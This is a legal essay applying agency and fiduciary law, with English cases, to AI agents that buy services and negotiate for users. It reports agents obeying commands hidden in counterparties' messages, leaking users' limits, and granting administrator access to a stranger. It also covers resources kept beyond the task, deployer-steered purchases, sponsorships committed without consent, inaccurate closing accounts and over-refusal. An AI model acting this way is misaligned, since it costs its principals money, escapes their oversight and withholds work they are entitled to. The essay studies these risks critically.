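The AI agent would supply most of the closing account and may get it wrong. It might list a file as deleted when the command failed, or leave out a machine it started 200 steps earlier. Diene's "oral instruction" entry had a similar weakness, because its only support was the word of the person who had to justify the payment.

Cissé won because he had the bank statements, which Diene had not written. An AI agent's principal can usually get similar evidence from the vendor's invoices, the cloud provider's usage figures and the access logs of its own systems. Comparing these with the agent's account would catch most missing payments and forgotten machines. The comparison would be more reliable if the agent could not alter the logs.

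However, outside records rarely show why a payment was made. The vendor's invoice shows a subscription for $240, and the firm could learn only from the AI agent's own notes that it was meant for later jobs. If the agent writes its explanation on Friday, when the firm asks, the explanation may be plausible but untrue. Requiring the agent to save a note of the purpose before each purchase gives the firm better evidence, since it can compare the note with the instruction and with what the agent then did. With such notes, a simple check could also stop this purchase by holding back any order whose stated purpose was not the survey.

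## The ban on self-dealing and the duty of loyalty

Of the $380 that the AI agent owes the survey firm, $60 is the vendor's credit, which never belonged to the firm. The firm did not lose that $60, but the ban on self-dealing applies even without a loss. Applying the ban to software first requires deciding whose gain would count as the AI agent's own.

### Loyalty and its limits on gain

Under the general duty in § 8.01 of the American Law Institute's text, an agent must be loyal and serve the principal's interests in everything connected with the agency. The next three sections deal with common temptations to be disloyal.

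Section 8.02 forbids an agent from acquiring a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's business, or by using their position. A purchasing manager who accepts a holiday from an office supplier breaches this duty, even if she would have chosen that supplier anyway. A trivial gift, such as a free pen, is presumably not material.

Under § 8.03, an agent may not be the other party to a transaction with the principal, or act for that party. If a firm asks an employee to sell its old van, she may not quietly buy it herself, because she would want a low price and the firm wants a high one. An AI agent could have the same conflict if the company that offers it also sells what the user is shopping for. For example, if a cloud company's assistant rents computing for the survey firm from that same company, it is on both sides of the transaction.

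Section 8.04 bars an agent from competing with the principal, or helping the principal's competitors, during the relationship. The agent may still use that time to prepare to compete after the relationship ends, for instance by looking for premises. This rule would cause trouble if applied literally to software, since the same model may be working for two rival bakeries at once. It makes more sense to treat each bakery's AI agent as a separate agent, provided that no information passes between them.

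The general duty also covers gains that fit none of these descriptions. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent whose principal sends her to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. She finds them for $9,000, bills the principal for $10,000 and keeps the difference. The principal gets the widgets at the expected price, and a spending limit of $10,000 would not have stopped the agent. The saving belongs to the principal only because the agent has a duty to act for the principal's benefit.

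The principal can waive any of these bans by consenting, but § 8.06 makes valid consent fairly hard to get. The agent must ask in good faith, deal fairly, and disclose every material fact that the agent knows or should know would reasonably affect the principal's judgement, unless the principal says that it already knows these facts or does not want to know them. So the purchasing manager who wants to keep the holiday has to disclose both the holiday and the other supplier's quote, which was 10% lower. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a type of act that one could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the work. A line in her contract allowing her to accept "any benefits" would probably be too vague. An agent who acts for both buyer and seller has to make the required disclosures to each of them.

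### Liability without loss or bad faith

English courts have applied the ban for 300 years, and their cases show that an agent can break it with little or no wrongdoing. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held a lease of a market's profits on behalf of a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, so the trustee took a new one for himself. Lord King, the Lord Chancellor, did not accuse him of fraud, and admitted that it might seem hard that the trustee was the only person in the world who could not have the lease. He still ordered the trustee to transfer it to the child and pay over the profits. Lord King thought that if trustees could take leases that landlords would not renew for the trust, few trusts would get their leases renewed.

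*Boardman v Phipps* (1967) went further, because the defendants had also made money for the trust. Boardman was the solicitor to a family trust that owned a minority of the shares in a textile company. Through that work he learned that the company was badly managed and its assets were worth much more than its share price suggested. The trust had neither the power nor the money to buy more shares. Boardman and one of the trust's beneficiaries bought nearly all the others, took control, and sold parts of the business at a large profit for every shareholder, including the trust. The House of Lords, by three votes to two, made them account for their profit because they had used information and an opportunity that came to them through acting for the trust, without the trustees' informed consent. They received a generous allowance for their work.

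In *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025), Irakli Rukhadze and two other businessmen asked the UK Supreme Court to change the law. They had worked for businesses that were helping the family of a dead Georgian billionaire find and recover his assets. The three planned to take over the work, disparaged the head of those businesses to the family, resigned, and eventually won the contract for themselves, making a net profit of $179 million. They argued that they could have made the same money by resigning before they did anything disloyal, and that a court should take from them only what they would not otherwise have earned.

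All seven justices rejected the appeal. Lord Briggs, who wrote for four of them, held that a court looks at the profit a fiduciary actually made from the position and does not speculate about what the fiduciary might have made by acting honestly. The three appellants had to pay about $134 million plus interest. The trial judge had let them keep 25% of the profit for their skill and effort, even though she found that they had resigned in bad faith.

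### Motives and honest agents

Judges have long given temptation as the reason for this strictness. Lord Herschell wrote in 1896 that the rule existed because, "human nature being what it is", people in positions of trust might let their own interests sway them. He did not think it rested on morality. The rule takes away any gain from giving in to the temptation.

A second reason is that the principal can rarely prove what influenced the agent. Suppose two suppliers offer a purchasing manager the same chairs for $10,000, and one also gives her $500. She chooses that supplier and says its delivery times were better. If her employer had to prove that the gift influenced her before it could recover the $500, it would usually fail, because only she knows why she chose that supplier. Lord Briggs makes the same point about the test that Rukhadze and his colleagues wanted. Working out what a fiduciary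 would have done otherwise depends mostly on facts that the fiduciary knows and the principal does not, and few principals would pay for an expensive lawsuit on those terms. An appeal judge said in 1874 that "the safety of mankind" required that no agent should be able to put a principal through such an inquiry.

The drawback of the rule is that it also makes honest people liable. In *Regal (Hastings) v Gulliver* (1942), a cinema company wanted to lease two more cinemas through a subsidiary, but their owner insisted that the subsidiary have £5,000 of capital or that the directors guarantee the rent personally. The directors would not give guarantees and concluded that the company could find only £2,000, so they bought shares in the subsidiary to help make up the difference. The deal went ahead and did well. New owners then took over the company, which sued the former directors for their profit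 and won, even though they had acted in good faith and the company had made an investment that it could not have afforded alone. The result seems to have protected only the principals of other, less honest directors.

Lord Briggs answers that fiduciaries can avoid the problem by asking for consent first, and that a court can soften the result by granting an allowance for work, skill and risk. The first point is stronger than the second, because the allowance is discretionary and its size is hard to predict. Lord Briggs regards this unpredictability as an advantage because it discourages people from relying on the allowance, but it also leaves fiduciaries who did nothing dishonest unsure what they will receive.

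These arguments apply differently when the agent is software. An AI agent has no savings to lose and no living to earn, so taking away a $60 credit does not wrong it. The unfairness objection therefore mostly disappears, though a strict rule could still stop an AI agent from doing something useful for its principal. The deterrence argument is also weaker, because an order to repay will not deter a model, but it may well deter the company that runs it. Motives are still hard to prove, since a model's own explanations are weak evidence of why it acted.

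### An agent with no interests

On one view of whose gain counts, an AI agent has no financial interests of its own to serve, so a credit that the vendor pays into the survey firm's own account is just a discount.

The credit may still be a bad discount. The computing cost $180, so a $60 credit lowers the real price to $120 only if the firm uses the vendor again. Otherwise the credit is worth nothing, and a rival that charged $150 would have been cheaper. An AI agent that took the credit at face value would have been careless but not disloyal.

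An AI agent with no interests of its own can still be disloyal, because training can give it preferences that work in much the same way. In another example from Riedl and Desai, a user wants a phonograph for less than $500, and two sellers offer identical ones. The agent chooses the more expensive seller because that seller says it is committed to ending animal cruelty, which matches values the model learned in training. No kickback is involved, but the user pays extra for a cause she may not share. Riedl and Desai conclude that an agent that puts its own values above the principal's falls short of the loyalty the law requires of a human agent.

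That seems right for a phonograph, and the AI agent could easily avoid the problem by showing the user both prices, mentioning the seller's commitment and letting her choose. But an AI agent would not therefore have to drop every value its user lacks. Riedl and Desai themselves make an exception for acts that break the law.

### The company behind the agent

In a more familiar form of self-dealing, an AI agent favors the company that deployed it over the user. Riedl and Desai describe a user who asks an agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $450 and for $425, and chooses the $450 offer because the deployer has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within her price limit but pays $25 more than she had to. She will probably never know, because the agent does not tell her about the cheaper offer.

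This agent would pass most of the checks that the other rules suggest. It kept to the task and the spending limit, and an honest account of the purchase would show $450 paid for an item worth having. Riedl and Desai point out that it would also count as helpful, honest and harmless, the three qualities developers commonly train for, at least as they have usually understood them. Each user loses only $25, but over a million such purchases, users would overpay by $25 million.

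A deployer can cause this with one line of text. Companies usually give a model standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the user does not see. Riedl and Desai note that OpenAI's published February 2025 rules for its models ranked these instructions above the user's. The rules included an example in which a seller's assistant declines to discuss a competitor's product. A shopper expects this from a shop's employee, but not from an assistant she has asked to shop for her.

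In the survey case, the deployer would be the "self" if the vendor paid the $60 into the deployer's account instead of the firm's. The firm's bill would be $180 either way. If a human buyer's employer had arranged such a payment without a client's knowledge, the client could claim the $60 without showing that any other vendor was cheaper, just as the child in *Keech* did not have to show that the landlord would have changed his mind. Whether the deployer owes the firm a fiduciary duty is a separate legal question, though *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes that companies behind conversational AI should owe one.

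Consent could make many such arrangements acceptable. A user might accept a free shopping agent that earns commissions, as many people accept free price comparison sites. Under § 8.06, though, a sentence in the terms of service saying that the company "may receive compensation from partners" would rarely be enough. The user could agree to commissions in advance, because they are a type of payment she could expect. But the $425 offer would affect her judgement, and the AI agent has that information, so it would have to tell her something like "This seller pays us a commission. Another seller has the same item for $25 less." Few users would then choose the more expensive seller, which is probably why a deployer might prefer the vaguer sentence.

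### Capacity for the system itself

Third, the gain could go to the AI system, as a greater ability to keep running and to act. Suppose the vendor's credit sits in an account that only the AI agent uses, and the agent does not mention the credit. At 50 cents an hour, $60 would keep a rented machine running for 120 hours, or five days, after the survey was finished. Although no person has become richer, this resembles a secret profit because the system has acquired resources through its position, without its principal's knowledge, and can use them for something else.

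The comparison doesn't require a theory of what AI systems want. In *Regal*, Lord Russell held that fiduciaries who profit from their position are liable even if they acted honestly. Similarly, a principal can object to a machine still running on Saturday whether the AI agent left it on to prolong its own operation or by mistake. When the ROME model mined cryptocurrency, the Alibaba team lost the computing power regardless of why the model did it.

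The law takes a secret profit back from a human agent partly because the agent should not benefit from it. Nothing suggests that a model enjoys having a credit balance. If a model keeps one, the risk to the principal is that the model could use it later, much as a former contractor could use a spare key.

It is also unclear what the "system" is. The session that analysed the survey ends on Friday, and the credit might then be available to another session of the same model, to a different model that the deployer has switched to, or to nobody. Lawyers can usually identify who received a profit, but for software that question may have no good answer. A principal can avoid it by asking where the resource went. If the firm doesn't control the $60 or doesn't know about it, the AI agent has failed in its duty, regardless of which software could spend the money.

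### A strict rule for software

The three answers disagree about who benefits, but one rule would cover them all: an AI agent may not acquire or keep anything of value that outlasts its task, or serves a purpose outside it, unless the principal has given informed consent. The rule would apply to a commission for the deployer, a credit for a favoured seller and an account that stays open after the work is done.

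Lord Leggatt's separate opinion in the UK Supreme Court comes close to such a rule. He considers the term "profit rule" misleading, since there is nothing wrong with making a profit as such. In his view, a fiduciary must not, without informed consent, use the principal's property, information or opportunities for the fiduciary's own benefit or for any purpose outside the fiduciary's authority. The second prohibition applies even to an agent with no interests of its own. Lord Briggs and three other justices disagreed with him about whether paying over profits is a duty in its own right or a remedy for a breach. The dispute had no effect on the result for human fiduciaries, but Lord Leggatt's version is easier to apply to software.

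The rule would hinder useful work if it banned everything an AI agent carries from one job to the next. Suppose the survey firm's AI agent saves a note saying that the answers arrive with dates in two formats, and keeps a short program it wrote to correct them. Both outlast the task, but they would save the firm money next quarter, and an employer would be annoyed if a human analyst threw them away.

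The law lets people keep much of what they gain at work. Lord Briggs gives the example of a car company director, who may bet on horses in his spare time and keep his winnings. A director of a racing stable may not do the same using what he learns at the stable, unless the company consents. The judge who first heard *Boardman* said that knowledge an agent picks up belongs to the principal only if it can fairly be described as the principal's property, as Boardman's detailed information about the textile company could.

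On this reasoning, the date-fixing program is not a problem if it stays in the firm's project folder, because the firm controls it and it is arguably part of the work the firm paid for. The note is also harmless there, as long as the firm has agreed to let the AI agent save notes and the firm can read and delete them. The firm could consent once to all such notes, since they are a type of thing it can expect the tool to produce.

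The result changes if the deployer copies the program into a library that serves all its customers. Many firms would agree to share a few lines of code that correct dates, particularly if they could use other customers' programs in return. But the deployer has to ask, and say whether the code contains anything about the firm. A competitor could profit from a note that the firm's customers complain mostly about late deliveries, so the AI agent should not pass that note to another of the deployer's customers, even if the firm has consented generally to sharing.

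Access is the clearest case for having no exceptions. An AI agent might keep a working key because the firm will probably have another survey in three months. This would save somebody a minute then, but it would leave the key usable in the meantime, when nobody needs it. If the firm wants the convenience, it can tell the agent to keep the key.

A strict rule of this kind has a large advantage over a ban on bad motives because someone can check whether the agent followed it. On Friday evening the firm can look for credits, accounts, running machines and copies without knowing why the AI agent created them. But the rule doesn't help with the $450 purchase if the deployer's reward isn't in any record the user can see. To detect that kind of self-dealing, she would need to know what the other sellers were charging.

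### Loyalty tests in negotiations

Researchers have begun to test AI agents for loyalty, mostly by having them negotiate for a simulated user. The most detailed test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench (Liu 2026, *Faithful Delegates?*), uses the Restatement's duties directly. It has 252 situations, such as a disputed bill, a rental deposit or the sale of a bicycle. In each, the AI agent faces seven versions of the other side, for a total of 1,764 scenarios. One version cooperates, and the others use tactics such as lowball offers, false deadlines, and commands hidden in their messages.

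The user gives the AI agent two prices, such as $400 and $350 for a bicycle. It can accept $400 or more without asking, must ask before accepting anything between $350 and $400, and must never go below $350. It also receives private facts that it should not reveal and, in some situations, documents that it may share only with permission. In 30% of situations, the user raises the minimum partway through the negotiation.

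A fixed program decides what the other side offers. It concedes more when the AI agent produces useful evidence, such as a receipt. If the AI agent reveals the user's minimum, the program offers exactly that amount and does not change its offer. Liu counts a "faithful success" when the AI agent gets the right outcome (which is sometimes to walk away) without accepting terms worse than the user's limit, exceeding its authority or revealing confidential information.

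Across 17 open-weight models (which anyone can download), the rate of faithful success ranged from 6% to 75% (see table). The models reached 13,755 agreements, and the AI agent breached at least one duty in 48% of them. A test that only counted deals would have scored every agreement as a success.

| Failure | Lowest and highest rate among the 17 models |
|---|---|
| Accepted terms worse than the user's limit | 1% and 26% of scenarios |
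| Accepted an offer or shared a document without the required approval | 2% and 23% of scenarios |
| Told the other side the user's limit | 2% and 80% of scenarios |
| Obeyed a command hidden in the other side's message | 5% and 57% of scenarios with such a command |

Nearly all the models were more likely to reveal the limit than to break it. Even the best one, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, sometimes revealed it. When an internet provider offered a customer a $140 credit, the model asked for $165 and added that the customer would file a complaint unless they agreed on $145 or more. Predictably, the provider settled at $145.

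Liu also wrote a simple program with fixed rules: share useful evidence, reveal nothing private, ask for a supervisor when the other side claims that its offer is final, and get approval whenever the instructions require it. The program succeeded faithfully in 92% of scenarios. It obtained an average of 70% of the possible gain above the user's limit, but none of that gain once Liu added one sentence revealing the limit. The 92% somewhat overstates the program's ability, because Liu wrote it knowing how the scenarios label sensitive documents. The result still shows that the tasks were possible and that the models failed because of how they used the information they had.

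Telling a model to be loyal helped very little. Liu tried three remedies on one model, Qwen3.5-9B, which had a faithful success rate of 30%:

- A checklist of fiduciary duties in its instructions made no clear difference.
- A piece of code that blocked binding steps without approval stopped nearly all the unauthorised agreements. But it did not read the model's messages, so the model went on revealing limits, and the overall rate barely improved.
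- A longer set of loyalty rules made matters worse. The model breached fewer duties, but it reached agreement in only 26% of scenarios instead of 59%, and faithful success fell by 7 percentage points.

A result from one small model is limited evidence, and a stronger model might make better use of a checklist. Liu did not test any models from the leading American companies' paid services, and turned off extended reasoning where it was optional. The other side was more ruthless than most real opponents. These results are better evidence of how loyalty fails than of how often it will fail in a paid product.

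### Leaking too much or refusing too much

The longer set of rules came from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* by Li and Shi (2026), who had met the same problem. Their PrincipalBench has 75 items in which an AI agent represents one party and talks to another. Some items test whether the agent gives in to pressure or reveals secrets. Others test whether it still does what its own principal asks, such as summarising the principal's notes about a car sale, because an agent that refused everything would leak nothing but be useless.

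Of 13 models, nine failed in at most 20% of runs, and three failed in more than half. Those three hardly ever leaked anything, but they refused or neglected legitimate requests in 67% of runs, compared with 14% for the nine. In Li and Shi's experiments, instructions and extra training could reduce leaks or refusals, but reducing one tended to increase the other, and they argue that this trade-off is a structural limit.

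Later results cast some doubt on that. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained small models against an opponent that tried to work out the user's secrets from each reply. They rewarded replies that advanced the user's task and penalized those that taught the opponent something useful. On PrincipalBench, one model's refusals and neglected requests fell from 41.7% to 11.1% after this training, while its leaks fell slightly, from 12.0% to 10.2%. Better training seems able to reduce both kinds of failure at once, at least in a model that starts out badly.

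Huang and colleagues also built a much larger test, LoyalAgent-Bench, with 10,298 examples. Part of it measures how much private information an opponent can recover from an AI agent's reply, giving more weight to more damaging facts. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 11% and GPT-5.5 scored 19%, so larger models leak private information too. GPT-5.5, for example, revealed a tenant's budget while negotiating the rent. The special training lowered a small Llama model's score from 37% to about 6%. Training another small model on mathematics improved its mathematics but did not make it reliably more loyal, which suggests that models will not become more loyal just by becoming more capable.

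The other part of LoyalAgent-Bench measures whether outsiders can mislead an AI agent into a bad decision. When shown fabricated endorsements and false claims of urgency, Claude Opus 4.8 made the decision supported by the genuine evidence in 88% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 84%. Instructing the models to be loyal did not raise either figure.

### Tests without a temptation

These three benchmarks measure leaks, bad bargains, excessive refusals and gullibility. They do not measure self-dealing, because neither the AI agent nor its deployer has anything to gain in them. Whatever the user loses goes to the other party. Liu uses "loyalty" more narrowly, to mean never accepting terms worse than the user's limit, so the agent that bought the $450 item for a user with a $500 limit counts as loyal.

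Huang and colleagues mention one exception, a set of tests called Loyal Agent Evals (Greenwood, 2026), which examines conflicts between an agent's incentives and its principal's interests. Such tests can be simple. A researcher could give an AI agent the same purchase many times, with one seller offering the goods at $425 and another offering identical goods at $450. In half the runs, a system prompt would add that the more expensive seller pays the deployer a commission. If the agent chose that seller in 2% of the ordinary runs and 30% of the others, the difference would measure how much the commission steered its choices, and nobody would have to work out the model's motives. The same method would work for the survey firm's $60 credit. The vendor could pay it to the firm in half the runs and to an account that only the AI agent can use in the other half. The researcher could then compare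 how often the agent chose that vendor and how often its final report mentioned the money.

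## Who gives an AI agent its authority and who answers for what it takes

The user is only one of several parties instructing an AI agent, so a deployer can steer the agent towards a seller that pays commission. In the survey case, the firm types a single instruction after the developer has trained the model and set rules for its behaviour, and after the deployer has written a system prompt and chosen the tools. Somebody has to identify which of the three is the principal before deciding whose limits count and who must pay for a purchase that breaks them.

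### Several hands on one agent

Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that an AI agent differs from an employee with several bosses because the company that trains it shapes its reasoning. A lawyer takes orders from her employer but still makes up her own mind. The user can neither see nor change most of what the company does in training. They cite a test of 23 models by Wu and colleagues (2026), in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. These models also promoted payday loans when a system prompt told them to.

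Outsiders can also give an AI agent instructions. In one case recorded by Shapira and colleagues (2026) and described by Cheong and colleagues, a stranger obtained administrator access from an AI agent by using a false display name. In another, an AI agent recognised that it should consult its owner before acting on an outsider's request about files, but complied without asking. The outsider had no authority to give, but limits set by the principal are of little use if the agent also follows other people's instructions.

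### Five ways to assign the roles

An earlier draft of the same paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, described five ways to fit the user, the AI agent and the company behind it into agency law. The latest version omits this list, but the list is still a good way to see what each choice would mean. One example is LitAI, a fictional literary agency whose software pitches new authors' books to publishers.

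| Assignment | Example | Consequence or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent is the user's agent | An assistant treated like a human one | Software cannot make an agreement, own property or lose a licence |
| The company is the user's agent and the AI agent is its subagent | LitAI's software acts for the author under LitAI | A subagent must answer to the author personally, which software cannot do |
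| The company is the user's agent and the software is its tool | LitAI itself represents the author | LitAI answers for everything the software does |
| The company is the principal and the user is the third party | An airline's own AI agent books the user a flight | The AI agent owes its loyalty to the airline |
| There is no agency | A chatbot looks up cheap flights, or a coding assistant updates the user's blog | The user has none of a principal's protections |

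The draft rejects the first two assignments and concludes that a company like LitAI should be the agent and take full responsibility. That seems right for LitAI, which has agreed to represent the author. The draft is less convincing when it excludes the coding assistant because it works under the user's name, since human agents often sign in their principals' names. A better reason is that agency requires someone to agree to act on the user's behalf and under the user's control, and a company that only licenses software may never have agreed to that.

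The survey firm's position therefore depends on what its deployer has promised. A deployer that offers to buy cloud services for its customers looks more like LitAI than one that sells a program for customers to run themselves. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) argues that a provider of such buying software could legally be its customer's agent, and would then bear an agent's liabilities. It adds that some providers might find it useful to call themselves agents in their terms, because courts know how to apply agency law.

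Other providers will use their terms to avoid those liabilities. According to *Agents Aren't Agents*, courts generally let the parties to an agency relationship modify fiduciary duties by contract if the principal consents, and users of large platforms routinely consent to terms they cannot negotiate. Some statutes set minimum requirements. California's Talent Agencies Act, for example, requires literary agents to hold a licence and forbids them to split fees with employers. Most of the work people now give to AI agents, such as managing email, is not covered by any such statute.

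### Developers as shadow principals

Even if the deployer is the firm's agent, that relationship leaves out the developer. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, uses the term "shadow principals" for the companies that design, build and market AI agents, a group that includes many deployers. Lee describes their influence over each transaction as "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete". In the survey case, the developer's training affects every purchase the AI agent considers, and the firm sees none of it, although the firm's instruction still decides most of what happens.

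The Restatement has rules for agents with more than one principal. Under § 3.16, two or more people can be coprincipals who appoint the same agent for the same transaction, as a couple might appoint one estate agent to sell their house. If their interests conflict, the agent can ask both to consent. Kolt considers this impractical for a popular AI system, which would need specific consent from perhaps millions of people. The survey firm has also never agreed to share its buyer with the developer, and it cannot consent to instructions it has not seen. According to the comments to § 3.14, a person can start a deal as a mere service provider and end it as an agent, but the comments assume that a court can find out who asked whom to do what.

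Developers have dealt with the problem by ranking instructions. OpenAI's published rules rank the company's instructions first, the deployer's second and the user's third. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models names the company, deployers and users as Claude's principals, to be trusted in roughly that order. It allows deployers to restrict what Claude does for users but not to turn Claude against them.

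For a subagent, agency law nearly reverses this order. *Agents Aren't Agents* reads § 3.15 as requiring a subagent to put the principal's interests above those of the agent who appointed it. LitAI's software would therefore have to prefer the author to LitAI, whereas under a plain ranking LitAI's system prompt would prevail. There is good reason for the ranking, since an AI agent that dropped every safety rule when its user asked would be dangerous.

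Some of a deployer's instructions are compatible with loyalty to the user. If a deployer tells its AI agent never to spend more than $1,000, it has narrowed the service, and an agent may agree to do less than the principal would like. But an instruction to prefer a partner's offers creates a conflict of interest, which requires the user's informed consent. A rule like Anthropic's, which distinguishes between these instructions, is closer to agency law than one that only ranks the deployer and the user.

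Lee wants to keep agency law but redesign fiduciary duties, including loyalty, to account for shadow principals. As The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises her article, courts have no clear basis for imposing certain duties on these principals because they fit none of the existing categories. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) proposes a duty of loyalty for both developers and deployers of consumer AI agents, particularly in fields such as finance and healthcare. If a deployer secretly kept a consumer's $60 credit, such a duty would let the consumer sue the deployer for its own disloyalty, without a court having to decide whether software can be an agent.

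A developer could not give all its users the loyalty a human agent owes one client. Kolt imagines two customers of the same company whose AI agents negotiate with each other over a price. The company cannot owe both customers the best result, but it could owe each a duty not to favour the other, pass on that customer's secrets or take an undisclosed payment. Those duties would cover most of what users have reason to fear.

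### Passing authority down a chain

An AI agent can also instruct other AI agents. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), it can do the work itself or hand it to a subagent whose abilities it fully knows, an outside AI agent it has come to trust, or one it has never worked with. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes subagents that do one part of a task, and often disappear when it is finished, from copies that persist and do their own work. The person responsible for the first AI agent must supervise all of them, even though a single agent working at machine speed is already too fast for a person to follow.

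Human agents normally may not delegate their work. Kolt sets out two exceptions from the comments to § 3.15. An agent may appoint a subagent if the principal's words or actions give the agent reason to believe the principal consents, or if an emergency requires action and the agent cannot reach the principal. The agent then answers to the principal for the subagent's conduct. A firm that buys a product advertised as a team of AI agents has probably consented to the subagents inside it, but not obviously to the team sending its customer table to a stranger's AI agent or hiring a freelancer.

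No one in a chain of delegation can pass on more authority than they hold. If the survey firm lets its AI agent spend up to $500, the agent cannot authorise a subagent to spend $600, because the subagent's authority also comes from the firm. The firm may still have to pay for the subagent's order if the subagent appeared to have authority and the vendor reasonably relied on that.

Total spending can exceed a limit even if every subagent obeys it. Suppose the AI agent divides the survey into four parts, starts a subagent for each, and gives each one a copy of the firm's instruction, including "spend at most $500". Each subagent then starts three more and copies the instruction to them.

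| Method | Subagents | Limit for each | Most they can spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the full limit to four subagents | 4 | $500 | $2,000 |
| Let each of them copy it to three more | 16 | $500 | $8,000 |
| Divide the limit among four, keeping $100 back | 4 | $100 | $400 |

In the second row, the subagents could spend 16 times what the firm allowed while each one's records showed that it was within budget. Dividing the money prevents this however many levels of subagents there are, as long as each AI agent passes on only parts of its own share. A subagent with $100 could give $30 to each of three others and keep $10.

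Dividing the money well is difficult because nobody knows in advance what each part will cost. Cheong and colleagues cite research by Bai and colleagues (2026), who found that a model can process up to 30 times as much text in one run of a coding task as in another run of the same task. The amount of text largely determines the bill. The models' estimates of their own use were also too low. One subagent may therefore run out of money just before it finishes while another has $70 to spare. The subagents could return what they don't need, or all draw on one shared balance.

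When an AI agent delegates part of a task, the task's purpose is easier to lose than the cap. If the agent tells a subagent only to "clean this table," it leaves out that permission to use the data ends on Friday. The agent should therefore pass on the firm's original words along with the subtask.

### Who pays when an AI agent goes too far

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells a March 2026 *New York Times* report about a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While the man slept, the AI agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The man told the organisers that he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. For Yao, the crucial question is whether the sponsorship was part of a plan the user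 had shared in or something the AI agent chose without consulting him.

If the AI agent is a tool, the person or firm using it is the obvious one to pay. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds an AI agent's owner ultimately responsible for it. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, similarly warned AI companies in September 2026 that the humans operating a "rogue" AI are accountable for it, not the tool, according to Bolt (2026) in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, interprets consumer protection law as making a company liable for what its autonomous agents do.

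Two years earlier, Ferguson had dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews. He objected to punishing a developer for the possibility that other people would use its general-purpose tool to deceive. The two positions are compatible if he means to hold companies responsible for AI agents they run themselves, but they leave open what a developer owes when a customer's AI agent goes wrong. His warning is a regulator's view, which courts need not share. The warning would help the man in the Davos case only if the company behind his AI agent had deceived him or treated him unfairly. In October, the FTC was planning to seek information and testimony from executives at leading developers, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*.

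Some scholars would treat the company behind an AI agent like an employer. An employer is liable for the negligence of employees acting within the scope of their employment, but not for a "frolic", when an employee goes off on business of their own. Yao compares a frolic to an AI agent that changes its intermediate goals without checking with the user. Cheong and colleagues think the comparison fails, because courts identify frolics partly by personal motives, and AI agents have none of the usual ones. In an earlier draft, they concluded that everything an AI agent does would therefore fall within the scope of its work, and the company would always be liable. This rule is simple and gives the company a strong reason to prevent overreach, but it no longer has much to do with employment law.

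Under § 7.05, an employer can also be liable for its own carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) extends this idea to people who use AI agents. A court could ask whether the survey firm looked into the product before buying it, and whether anyone read the spending alerts. These questions are about human conduct, so the court could answer them without a theory of what the software intended. However, Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that if liability depends on control, an operator could escape liability by controlling its AI agent less.

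The third candidate is the developer. If an AI agent is a product, its maker can be liable for a defect even if the maker was careful, whereas someone harmed by a service usually has to prove a lack of reasonable care. Cheong and colleagues point out that such a claimant may also be unable to show whether the training, the system prompt or a tool caused the harm. They suggest that when one party holds the evidence, courts could presume against that party. California's AB 316, as Yao describes it, already stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy alone as a defence.

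After AI models under test broke into outsiders' systems in the summer of 2026, SecureWorld's *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs* (2026) compared the company responsible to the owner of a dog that bites. But *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt existing US law covers rogue AI agents, while the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than new rules to keep AI safe.

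Kolt suggests choosing among the candidates by asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. The firm is a strong candidate to pay for the $2,400 plan, since it could have lowered the account's limit in ten minutes. A $500 limit would still have allowed the $240 subscription, but the deployer could have made its AI agent state a purpose before each purchase and blocked any purchase that didn't fit the task. The deployer is therefore the stronger candidate to pay for the subscription.

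### Judging an agent without intentions

Before holding anyone liable, a court must find that a legal wrong occurred, and many legal wrongs depend on a state of mind. An employee commits fraud if she tells a vendor that her firm is a charity to get a discount, knowing that it isn't. If an AI agent makes the same false claim, there may be no one who intended to deceive the vendor.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ayres and Balkin propose judging AI agents by objective standards. Kolt reports that they would also let the law attribute an intention to the AI agent. In their view, using an AI agent instead of a person should not lower anyone's duty of care. A court could then compare the false sentence with what a careful human buyer would have written, and hold the firm to that standard.

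This removes an excuse that would otherwise become more useful to firms as they automated more of their work. But it settles only whether the conduct fell short, and the court must still decide which of the user, the deployer and the developer is responsible. Cheong and colleagues add that AI agents have no profession whose licensing exams and malpractice cases could establish what careful conduct looks like. Comparing an agent with a human avoids that difficulty for tasks people do every day, such as buying cloud services. It gives less guidance on work that no person could do, such as coordinating 16 subagents at once.

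### When the principal wants too much

The largest gap in agency law appears when the principal itself wants the AI agent to take a great deal. Suppose an investor gives an AI agent $50 million and tells it to acquire as much computing power as it can. Every purchase is within its actual authority. The investor is happy to pay, so no vendor needs to rely on apparent authority. The agent keeps perfect accounts and takes no commission. It has satisfied all four rules. The duty of loyalty may even give it a reason to buy more, since stopping at $10 million to leave some machines for other people would put their interests ahead of its principal's.

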